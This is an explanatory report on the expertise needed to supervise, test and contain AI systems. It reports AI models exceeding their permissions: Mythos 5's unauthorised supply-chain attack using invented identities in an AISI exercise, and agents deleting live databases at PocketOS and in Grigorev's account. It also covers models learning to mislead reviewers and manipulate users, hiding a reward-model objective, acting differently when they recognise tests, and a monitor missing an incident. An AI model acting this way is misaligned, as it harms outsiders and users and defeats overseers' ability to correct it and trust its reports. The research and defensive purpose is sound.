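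The training made the answers more convincing without making the model better at the tasks. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the texts and by 18.3 points on the programs. The model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write code that passed the simple tests a hurried reviewer would run. It learned this without anyone training it to deceive, because reviewers sometimes approved wrong answers and the training rewarded whatever had made those answers look right.

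The reviewers were short of time and would probably have caught some of the errors with more. But later evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond that experiment. Also in 2024, Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with the rest, so a supervisor who read a random sample of conversations could easily have seen nothing wrong.

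In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from standard evaluations and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

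A high approval rate is weak evidence of good work when developers trained the model to win approval. To find out how often they are fooled, supervisors need some cases where they later learn the right answer from a source other than the model.

### Formal proof checkers

Mathematics has the best-developed example of a check that persuasive writing cannot influence. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof so exactly that a computer can check every step. A Lean proof splits the task into steps so small that checking them requires no judgement. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense in such a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. A reviewer can trust the checker without trusting the model, because the checker is a small program that other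 people have examined closely.

Checking proofs by computer, with software such as Lean, saves experts a lot of work. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and experts spent months verifying it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, more than any person could read with care.

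On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about how many arithmetic steps certain calculations need. The conjecture concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and columns, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but the determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

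More exactly, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's paper gives a lower bound on the size of any algebraic circuit for the permanent of an *n* × *n* table. An algebraic circuit is a calculation built from additions and multiplications that can reuse intermediate results. The bound is

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)),

where *c* is a positive constant. A polynomial such as *n*¹⁰⁰ equals 2^(100 log *n*) when the logarithm is to base 2. Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows 100 log *n*, or any other fixed multiple of log *n*, no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

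Both proofs come with Lean versions, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers the proofs certified well beyond what a journal would normally demand. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean code about 73,000 lines. A reviewer does not have to follow either, because Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions. The reviewer still has to confirm that the definitions and the conclusion are the intended ones.

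### Checking the formal statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but state something false. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The code lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ equals 0³.

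Lean would accept that statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it in Lean. The checker therefore offers some protection against formal statements that are accidentally too strong, but none against statements that are too weak. If the definition of a circuit in the VP ≠ VNP code did not allow a calculation to reuse intermediate results, the theorem would cover only a more limited kind of calculation. It would still be true, and Lean would accept the proof. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to know that the definition should allow reuse and notice that it did not.

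Such gaps occur in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would wrongly assume that it did.

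In a more extreme case, a repository's author offers it as a proof that P = NP, which would mean that whenever a problem's answers are easy to check, they are also easy to find. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (2026) found that the Lean code compiles, with no unproved steps and no suspicious assumptions in 2,757 declarations. Its theorems are valid, but they do not imply that P = NP.

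A hurried reader could easily mistake a proof that VP ≠ VNP for a proof that P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that it is not one, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Checking the proof in Lean would not correct this mistake, because the reader has misunderstood what the theorem means.

The work needed to check a statement varies greatly. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reviewer has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. According to Xena, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. A computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, depends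 on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the catalogue incomplete and the theorem false.

AI systems can help compare the Lean proof with the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models did this for another recent result, the refutation of a long-standing assumption about how long some problems take to solve. This is a form of AI critique and has the same weakness, since the reviewing model may share a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the proof.

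Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) also object, in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the check need not show that the written proof was correct. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations that describe fluid flow. The objection matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it, but the theorem is still true if the formal statement expresses it correctly and Lean accepts any proof of that statement.

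The reviewer of a formal proof thus needs to know the subject well enough to recognise the right definitions, and Lean well enough to read them. Far more people can do this than could have proved VP ≠ VNP. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work the same way. New problem statements go through careful review, and software verifies the solutions.

### Choosing what to prove about software

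In mathematics, the reviewer usually has a published conjecture to compare with the formal statement. For most software, nobody has written down exactly what the program should do, so someone must first choose which property to prove.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work has historically taken years of expert effort. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

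The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) explains in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into properties to prove, so it did not have to devise a new property for each library. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. A fuzz test can show that none of the inputs it tried caused a crash, while the proof covers every input up to the size limit. This is a great improvement on the clean test record, which could never rule out a rare failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and while producing them Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

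But "does not crash" was a convenient property partly because it means the same thing for every program. A library that converts milligrams to micrograms could satisfy it and still multiply by 100 instead of 1,000. To rule that out, somebody has to state the correct conversion as a property and ask for a proof of it. OpenNET mentions that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, follows the published standard for that format. In that case, a description of the correct behavior already existed.

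Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, the exact description of what the software should do and under what assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the unit conversion example shows that they are right. A hospital could have its database program verified without employing anyone who could write the proof, but it would still need a person who knows that two patients can share a name and a birthday, and another who can express this as a formal property.

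### Judgement without an answer key

Only the results will show whether a research project was a good choice, and they may take years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had no right answers to check against, so they measured agreement with experienced researchers.

Four researchers scored each model-written proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by comparing the two pairs' preferences. It was 53% before the discussions and 68% among the revised preferences in which researchers reported strong confidence. For the final test, they kept only confident preferences where the proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 comparisons, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50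 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The 77% agreement rate therefore comes from unusually clear cases, after discussion. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert's preference poorly predicts another's. The figure also doesn't show how often the experts are right, since they may agree on a project that later fails.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of the comparisons, or about 55 of the 92. Guessing would match 46 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so even this result is less than two standard deviations above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

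With only 92 comparisons, small differences between models mean little. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that the researchers seem to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable did very little reasoning, so neither gave a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with the researchers may sometimes be right, but a supervisor cannot tell when, which is a reason not to treat the model's preference as decisive.

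The discussions may be the most useful part of the study for supervisors. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which a colleague can quickly correct. A hospital choosing between two research projects proposed by an AI system could have two specialists score them separately and then compare their reasons. They might still choose the wrong project, but they would be less likely to do so because one of them had overlooked part of a proposal.

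## The expertise needed to test an AI system

A doctor who approves a letter judges only that letter. Before the hospital adopts the program, somebody also has to judge how well it will write future letters, which takes more than medical knowledge. A tester has to decide what to measure, choose realistic tasks, get the system to show everything it can do, work out which conclusions the results support, read long records of the system's behaviour, and keep the test itself from doing harm.

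### Deciding what a test measures

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference benchmark, a system reads two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It was right about 67% of the time, even though it could not compare the two sentences. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right about 34% of the time. The classifier did better because the people who wrote the second sentences had unintentionally left clues to the answers in their wording. To write a contradiction, for example, they often used a word like "nobody" or had someone in the scene fall asleep.

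A high score on this benchmark could therefore come partly from spotting words. Gururangan and colleagues discovered this by running a system that ought to have failed, and a tester can do the same on almost any benchmark with little effort.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. A hospital that asks for "accurate letters" has the same problem, because it hasn't said whether a letter is accurate when every dose is right but a warning is missing. A doctor has to decide that, but the tester has to notice that it is undecided and write a scoring rule that two readers would apply the same way.

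### Realistic tasks and full ability

About a quarter of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used convenient material, such as existing exams. One example they give is a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles harder numbers.

The hospital could draw its test records at random from last year's patients, but if only 2% of the records have two medication lists, a sample of 300 would contain about six, too few to estimate the program's error rate on them reliably. A tester who knows that these records cause errors might instead take 150 of them and 150 others. Suppose the program gets 10% of the first group wrong and 1% of the second. The error rate across the whole sample is 5.5%, but weighting each group by its share of real use gives 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%,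 or about 1.2%.

A low score may mean that a system lacks an ability or only that the tester failed to draw it out. An AI agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that lets the model use tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

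Even a limit on the length of a test run can distort the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated security exercises to see whether agents would attack outsiders without permission. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before their planned end. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) warns that the model's measured attack rate may therefore be too low.

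### Statistics and long transcripts

Suppose the hospital tries two programs on the same 500 records, and program A writes 20 faulty letters while program B writes 30. If the tester treats these as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, so the programs might be equally good. But the tester can also compare the programs record by record. If both failed on 15 records, then A alone failed on 5 and B alone on 15. Equally good programs would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time, so this comparison gives fairly good evidence that A is better.

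Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Even a correct confidence interval can give a false sense of precision, because it usually doesn't account for uncertainty about which analysis to use. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's index of benchmark scores, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

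Scores also don't show how a system reached its result. To find out, a tester reads transcripts, the step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning and actions, but there can be far too many for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, which Anthropic discovered only while collecting material to share with METR. One of the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident.

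Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one per minute would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them all. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found all four known cases, which is some evidence that it worked, but four is a small sample, and unknown cases may be harder to recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed one of the incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the transcripts that the monitoring system passed, and judge the model's actions separately from its explanations for them.

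### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

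The agents could do this without breaking out of the test environment because AISI had given them open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly to measure what a capable attacker could do. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs with adequate instructions. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, and its security team noticed unusual network traffic only after the fact.

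Anthropic's four incidents had a different cause. An evaluation partner built the tests and told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

The open connection also made AISI's results harder to interpret. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A 95% confidence interval calculated as if the runs were independent, about 11% to 35%, therefore understates the uncertainty about the true rate.

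AISI now requires a justification for internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Its general principle is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026). A person can be very good at designing benchmarks without knowing how to build such an environment, so a team that tests agents also needs a network security specialist.

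### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have lacked the information that they were real. It might also have stopped if someone had explicitly forbidden the attack, or it might have been poor at weighing evidence.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested these explanations by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. When an agent's record grows too long, its software condenses it into a summary from which the agent continues. The researchers replaced misleading words in this summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and simulated the results of every action so that nothing reached the internet. In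 separate runs, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it went on preparing or carrying out the attack in every replay. Missing information therefore cannot be the main reason it continued, at least in the replays.

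The researchers then kept the 16 clarifications and added a section that told the model not to attack. The model continued the attack in only 3 of 25 replays, so the lack of an explicit prohibition in July may have mattered a great deal. But 3 in 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 30%, which is far too high for an agent with access to real people. A prohibition in the operator's own instructions might work better than one in a summary, but the replays did not test that.

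To examine how the model weighed evidence, the researchers listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. It gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain the errors. All of the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish a task influences the conclusions drawn from the evidence.

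The comparison between models is better evidence for this than the one-sidedness is. The maintainer was in fact a person, so good arguments were available for that claim, while a model arguing against it could hardly avoid bad ones.

The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often gave the right answer and attacked anyway in the replays. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, this mismatch between answer and action was clear in only three. A tester who had asked just one of these questions would have reported a much wider or narrower problem depending on which one they chose.

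### Evaluation awareness

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the July behaviour was an isolated case. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason in its reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
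| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the harm or the limits of the task, which is more reassuring unless it behaved well because it recognised a test.

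Testers can detect evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or by asking it afterwards what the exercise was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The question may have prompted the thought, or the model may have recognised the test earlier without writing it down, so neither figure shows how often awareness affected its behaviour. The newer Anthropic models showed much more awareness on both measures.

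Testers can also show a model transcripts from tests and from real use and ask it to tell them apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A more direct method is to suppress the internal activity that seems to represent being tested. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some cases, which suggests that the model's awareness of being tested had been improving its behaviour.

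The effect on what a test proves is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and suppose it never misbehaves in those runs. If it misbehaves at rate *u* when it does not recognise a test, the tester will measure

*r* = (1 − *a*)*u*.

If *a* is 90%, a measured rate of 1% means *u* is 10%. If the model recognises every test, the tester will measure zero whatever *u* is.

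A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the model recognised the tests. AISI ran Opus 5.5 through its scenarios 300 times, and the model never attempted a delivery. By the rule of three, that would put the rate of attempts below about 1%. If the model had recognised the test in 80% of those runs, only 60 would be informative, and the bound would rise to 5%. It would rise further because the 300 runs were three repetitions of 100 scenarios, so they were not fully independent. More tests of the same type would not help much if the model recognised them too.

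*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of better training or greater awareness. AISI acknowledges that its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Awareness that its surroundings are simulated can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra's 32% in the table may therefore overstate what it would do outside a simulation.

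Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence, because models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are not. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal use. The recommendation seems right, because a supervisor cannot rely on a model that behaves well only when it recognises that the people it could harm are real.

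A model's awareness that it is being tested probably matters less for errors of ability. A letter-writing program that confuses two similar drug names will do so whether or not it recognises a test. Awareness matters most for conduct that a model can adjust, such as deception or exceeding its permissions, and realistic tests are hardest to build for this kind of conduct. Full simulation makes a test safe, as in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), but it also gives the model more clues that it is in a test.

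### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Most tests check for a known type of failure, whereas in an audit, testers look for anything that might be wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether people can do this by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers trained the model on documents they had written about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It went on to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. It also learned not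 to reveal this aim when asked.

The four teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what, and had three days to find out. Three of them had access to the model's training data and its weights (the numbers set by training). All three found the objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes. They questioned the model, searched the data for suspicious material, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

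Only one team worked in the restricted condition, so chance or differences in skill could explain some of this. The task may also have been easier than it would be in practice, because the training data contained documents that described the biases outright. A harmful tendency that emerges by accident may not be described anywhere in the training data.

AI agents have since attempted the same audit. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave one agent tools to question the model, search its data and examine its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. A different agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88% of them distinguished models with the behaviour from normal ones.

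Recognising a correct report may be a bigger obstacle than the low success rate of single attempts. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would have a 75% chance of at least one success, but someone would then have to pick out the right report from the wrong ones. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing agents on 56 models with 14 types of hidden behaviour. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to improve an agent's audits, because an agent, like a human auditor, also has to use a tool well and interpret the results.

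### Access and the right to publish

An outside tester with every skill described here may still be in the position of the fourth team. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before release, cannot reveal harm that occurs while a company uses earlier versions internally. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot observe by questioning a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because its business is testing models and it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

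In autumn 2026 two companies began to give outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with a lighter review that METR published in October under older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

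| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review under the older terms | One internal Anthropic report | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication, but did neither |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can redact set categories of information and decides what belongs in them |
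| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever the scope agreed with each assessor covers | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR used the new access to estimate Anthropic's rate of progress. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. But readers cannot check most of what they learned because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence.

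In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with four companies, METR could say that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Deeper access let METR see more of the evidence but left the public more dependent on its judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The terms announced a month later addressed part of this criticism by ruling out a veto over findings. However, Anthropic can still revoke any power they give METR, and two and a half full-time staff is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. This does not show that METR's conclusions are wrong, but a reader who doubts them can do little to check them.

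The British Parliament faces the same difficulty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. If the committee receives one, it will still need people who can judge the statistics, the choice of benchmarks and the evidence that METR could not publish.

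## The expertise needed to limit what an AI system can do

Testing leaves some failures undiscovered, so somebody also has to limit the damage they can do. That person needs to know which accounts the AI system can use, which data and tools those accounts reach, where the backups are, and how much money the system can spend. This knowledge matters more for limiting damage than knowledge of the model does, and a researcher who trains language models may have none of it.

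### Instructions and permissions

An instruction is text that a model reads, such as "never delete a record". A permission is a setting in other software, such as a database rule that blocks every deletion by the agent's account. A model may fail to follow an instruction, but it cannot exceed a permission that somebody has set correctly.

Instructions are still worth giving. In the replays of the AISI incident, an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, though the model went ahead in 3 of 25.

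Permissions are also much easier to check. To show that a model breaks an instruction less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a violation. To check a permission, the administrator can log in to a copy of the database with the agent's account and try to delete a record. One refusal is strong evidence, because the database applies the same rule to every such request. It is harder to think of the other ways the agent could delete something, such as using a password that somebody left in a file.

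### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

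1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that did not match. A credential is a password or similar secret that gives access to a system.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted the PocketOS database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do this, and found an API token, a credential for use by programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
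4. It sent Railway a single request with the token. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
5. The volume held the live data. It also held its own backups, so they disappeared too, and the newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway later restored the data.

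When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything afterwards, so this answer, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is better evidence of what was wrong with the instructions. The rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command. Whoever writes a list of prohibitions has to foresee each kind of harm, or word the list broadly and hope that the model interprets it sensibly.

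Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit what a token can do. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him that a token for managing domains could delete data. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the choice was not obvious. However, none of the tokens he lists is restricted to one kind of operation. A token created to manage domains, even if limited to the live environment, could therefore probably still have deleted the live volume.

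| What went wrong | What would have prevented it | Competence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a token it did not need | Keeping tokens out of files the agent can open | Knowing where the company's credentials are |
| A token for domains could delete data | A token restricted to domains, if Railway had offered one | Designing and checking permissions |
| One request deleted the volume at once | A delay, or confirmation by a person | Designing software for irreversible actions |
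| The backups disappeared with the data | A copy under a separate account | Planning backups |
| After 30 hours, Railway could not say whether it could recover the data | A rehearsed recovery | Planning for failure |

PocketOS and Railway each lacked part of this competence, none of which concerns how Claude works. AI literacy could have taught Crane that a model may break a written rule, but not what the token allowed.

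### The value of a better instruction

Suppose a hospital's AI agent does 500 tasks a week, and 1 task in 10,000 leads it to take a destructive action. The expected number of destructive actions is 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 a week, or one every 20 weeks. If better instructions halve the rate, the hospital can expect one every 40 weeks.

That is a real improvement, but over a year of 26,000 tasks the probability of at least one destructive action falls only from

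1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 93%

to about 73%. A quiet start would also prove little. Even at the original rate, the agent has a 27% chance of getting through its first half-year without an incident, and by then its supervisors may have decided to trust it with more.

If all of these actions depend on one credential, removing it closes that route completely. The agent may still try to delete the database, but the attempt will fail. This works even if nobody knows that the rate was 1 in 10,000, which hardly anyone could measure. But the administrator has to look for other routes, such as a second token or a backup program that can also delete files.

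### A deletion by someone who knew the tool

Two months before the PocketOS incident, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database of his online course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems to match a written description. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

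Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, begins with his decision to run a new website in the same setup as the course platform. This would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and Claude advised against it. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without this file, Terraform treated the existing systems as if they did not exist and began to duplicate them. Grigorev noticed and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates, so he told Claude to delete them.

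Grigorev then gave Claude an archive from the old computer so that it could compare the two sets. Claude unpacked the old state file over the new one, so Terraform's record now listed the live platform. Claude then ran the command that destroys everything in the record, which deleted the database and the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

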